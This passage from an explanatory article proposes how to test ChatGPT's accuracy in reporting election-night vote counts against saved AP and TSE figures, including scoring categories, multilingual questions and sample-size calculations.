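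The Brazilian studies do not help measure whether ChatGPT reports election results accurately. For example, ITS Rio (2026) monitored seven chatbots for candidate rankings, poor sources and false information, and The Brazilian Report described answers given before the first vote.

In the United States, OpenAI planned to keep its election operations centre active until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI. Staff there could have noticed a problem with ChatGPT's figures, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a record of any incidents.

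The lack of complaints is some evidence that nothing went badly wrong. If ChatGPT had shown test results to everyone, or named the wrong party as the winner of the Senate for an hour, journalists would probably have noticed. Smaller faults could easily have gone unnoticed, because a user who sees a plausible total that is ten minutes old, or the votes from a neighbouring House district, has no particular reason to complain.

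Some evidence from those nights may still exist in users' saved conversations. A researcher could prove that a particular mistake happened by comparing a reliably timestamped conversation with archived figures from AP or the TSE. The researcher could not estimate how common such mistakes were from these conversations, because people are more likely to save and share an answer that looks odd.

### A test for the next election night

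AP's agreement with OpenAI runs through the 2028 general election, so testers will have other chances to measure accuracy properly. They have to prepare almost everything beforehand, because they can't go back later to collect the answer ChatGPT was giving at 9:15.

#### The questions

The tester should decide which questions to ask, and when, before the first results arrive. Otherwise they may be tempted to focus on whichever race is in the news, or to repeat a question because the first answer looked wrong.

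For each race, four kinds of question would cover most of what people want to know: who won, who is ahead, how much of the vote has been counted, and whether the result is final. The tester should vary the wording, as real users do, and send most questions in new conversations, with ChatGPT's memory switched off, and the rest as follow-ups.

When testers ask a question matters as much as how they word it. Before the polls close, the correct answer is that there are no results yet. The hardest period is after the polls close, while the totals are changing quickly. Testers also need to question ChatGPT just before and just after AP calls a race. A tester who starts the next morning will mostly be asking about races that AP has already called.

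A Brazilian test should be in Portuguese, and an American test should include Spanish as well as English. In ISD's audit, GPT-5.5's score fell from 89.3 per cent in English to 82 per cent in Spanish, mainly because the share of wrong, outdated or incomplete answers rose by seven points. IFPG found refusals, faults or missing answers for 32 per cent of its Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

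Difficult questions should go on a separate list, because they would produce more errors than ordinary ones and exaggerate the overall error rate if mixed into the main sample. The list could include questions about a state with no Senate race, two candidates with the same surname, a ranked-choice count and a town too small for AP's local coverage.

#### A saved copy of AP's figures

The tester needs a record of AP's vote totals, race calls and update times for every moment of the test. An AP customer could save each update from the feed. Anyone else could save AP's public results pages once a minute, which is less exact but probably good enough. The computers that record ChatGPT's replies and AP's figures must have synchronized clocks.

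Suppose AP publishes three versions of a count.

| Time | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 p.m. | 500,000 | 480,000 |
| 9:04 | 512,000 | 495,000 |
| 9:09 | 520,000 | 523,000 |

For example, ChatGPT might reply at 9:11 that candidate A leads by 512,000 votes to 495,000. If AP had published those totals but replaced them at 9:09, the answer would be two minutes out of date and name the wrong leader. If ChatGPT had instead replied "520,000 to 495,000", it would have combined two versions into a count AP never published. Without saved copies of both versions, a tester could not tell that the two errors had different causes.

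AP's count can contain mistakes, so the tester should go back after certification and mark any race in which AP's figures were wrong.

In Brazil the tester should also save the TSE's totals. *TSE descarta interferência estrangeira no 1º turno e explica atraso na apuração* (2026), an article from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik Brasil, reports that the TSE's president blamed the slow first-round count on data congestion. If ChatGPT's total had stopped updating that evening, the cause could have been the TSE, AP or OpenAI. A saved copy of the TSE's totals would at least show whether the TSE had published anything newer.

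#### Five separate scores

A single accuracy score would hide most of what a developer needs to know. The table suggests five.

| Score | What the tester records | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong race | Whether the office, place, date and seat match the question | The 2024 Senate result in reply to a question about 2026 |
| Wrong number | Whether the totals match any version AP published | A's and B's votes swapped |
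| Wrong status | Whether the reply describes the race correctly as open, called or certified | "A won" before any race call |
| Delay | Minutes since AP replaced the figures in the reply | A total that AP replaced 12 minutes earlier |
| Missing source | Whether the reply names AP or another source and gives the time of the figures | Correct totals with neither |

If ChatGPT picks the wrong race, the tester should not also check the numbers, because that would count one mistake twice. The median delay and the delay for the slowest 5 per cent of replies are more useful than the average, which a single race that has stopped updating can distort. Google refreshes AP's results about once a minute, so two minutes would be a fair limit on delay for a first test.

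The tester should also record whether an out-of-date answer named the wrong leader. A total 200 votes out of date hardly matters in a landslide, but the same delay in Mississippi's Senate race could have shown the wrong candidate ahead.

Testers should count refusals and referrals separately. If ChatGPT receives 100 questions, refers 40 users to AP and gets 6 of the other 60 answers wrong, its error rate is 6 per cent of all questions but 10 per cent of the questions it answered. A chatbot could lower the first rate by answering fewer questions, so testers should publish both.

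Software can compare the numbers, but people should check how each answer describes the status of the race, because "A has all but won" is neither a race call nor a plain description of the count. If the grader wrongly fails even 1 per cent of correct answers, a chatbot that makes no mistakes will appear to make 30 in a test of 3,000 answers. ISD estimated that the AI model it used to code the leading questions was between 92 and 100 per cent accurate. That was accurate enough for broad comparisons but would not be for this test. Two people should therefore review every apparent failure and a random sample of the answers that passed.

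### How many answers a test needs

A test that finds no errors can put an upper limit on the error rate, but it can't prove that the rate is zero. If ChatGPT gets a share p of its answers wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, that chance is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller if p is higher. A tester who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

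If a tester finds no errors in n answers, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. A test therefore needs about 3,000 answers to support an error rate below 0.1 per cent. Each error the tester finds raises that number.

| Errors found | Answers needed to support a rate below 1% | Answers needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
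| 3 | 775 | 7,760 |

A test of 300 answers is too small to find rare mistakes reliably. If ChatGPT got one answer in a thousand wrong, such a test would find no mistakes about three times in four.

The same arithmetic applies to States United's second round, which found no errors in ChatGPT's responses. If ChatGPT supplied about a quarter of the nearly 1,000 responses, a true error rate of up to 1.2 per cent would still be consistent with that result. Even a rate of 1.2 per cent would be a clear improvement on 8.2 per cent.

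#### Why 3,000 answers may be worth far fewer

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers about the same race are not. If OpenAI has linked a House district to the wrong record, every answer about that district will be wrong, and if the link is right, more questions about the district add little information.

Answers about the same race tend to be right or wrong together, so statisticians divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers about each race and ρ measures the strength of that tendency from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, 3,000 answers from 120 questions about each of 25 races are equivalent to only about 120 independent answers. Even if all 3,000 are correct, the test can show only that the error rate is below about 2.5 per cent.

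If the tester instead asks six questions about each of 500 races, the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,500 independent answers, and the limit falls to 0.2 per cent. The 2026 midterms had roughly 500 races for Congress and governor. The value of ρ is unknown, so the tester should estimate it from the results, or assume a high value if there are too few errors to estimate it.

Brazil offers fewer races. In the first round of 2026, voters chose a president, and each state and the Federal District chose a governor and two senators. That makes 55 contests, not counting the legislative lists. A Brazilian test could still detect a frequent problem, but it would need several elections to show that the error rate is very low.

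Some faults affect every race at once. If the connection to AP fails for 20 minutes, a tester will find hundreds of late answers that night but may find none on another night. Testing on one election night gives only one chance to see such a failure, however many questions the tester asks.

#### What 1 per cent means for users

If ChatGPT answers two million questions about election results, about the number of referrals it gave in November 2024, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 20,000 wrong answers, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 2,000.

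The number of questions in 2026 is unknown, and surveys of chatbot use are a poor guide to it. Wilkins cited a Pew Research Center survey from late October in which 8 per cent of American voters said they had used a chatbot for election information, far below the two in five Americans in the survey that Schaul and Duncan cited. The surveys may not be comparable, since Pew's covered chatbots and the other covered AI in general.

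The error rate users see also depends on which races they ask about. Suppose ChatGPT gets 0.2 per cent of answers wrong for major races and 5 per cent for local ones. If 90 per cent of users' questions are about major races and the rest are about local ones, the overall error rate is 0.68 per cent. A test with equal numbers of questions about major and local races would give 2.6 per cent. Each figure is correct for its mix of questions, so a tester should publish the rate for each type of race and let readers combine them.

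OpenAI knows the real mix of questions and could measure accuracy directly. It could draw a random sample of 3,000 results questions from election night, remove personal details, and compare the replies with the AP figures that ChatGPT had at the time. The result would not be very convincing unless an outside reviewer chose the sample and checked the grades. OpenAI could also test ChatGPT on thousands of questions using the made-up counts in AP's pre-election test results, and fix the mistakes before anyone votes.
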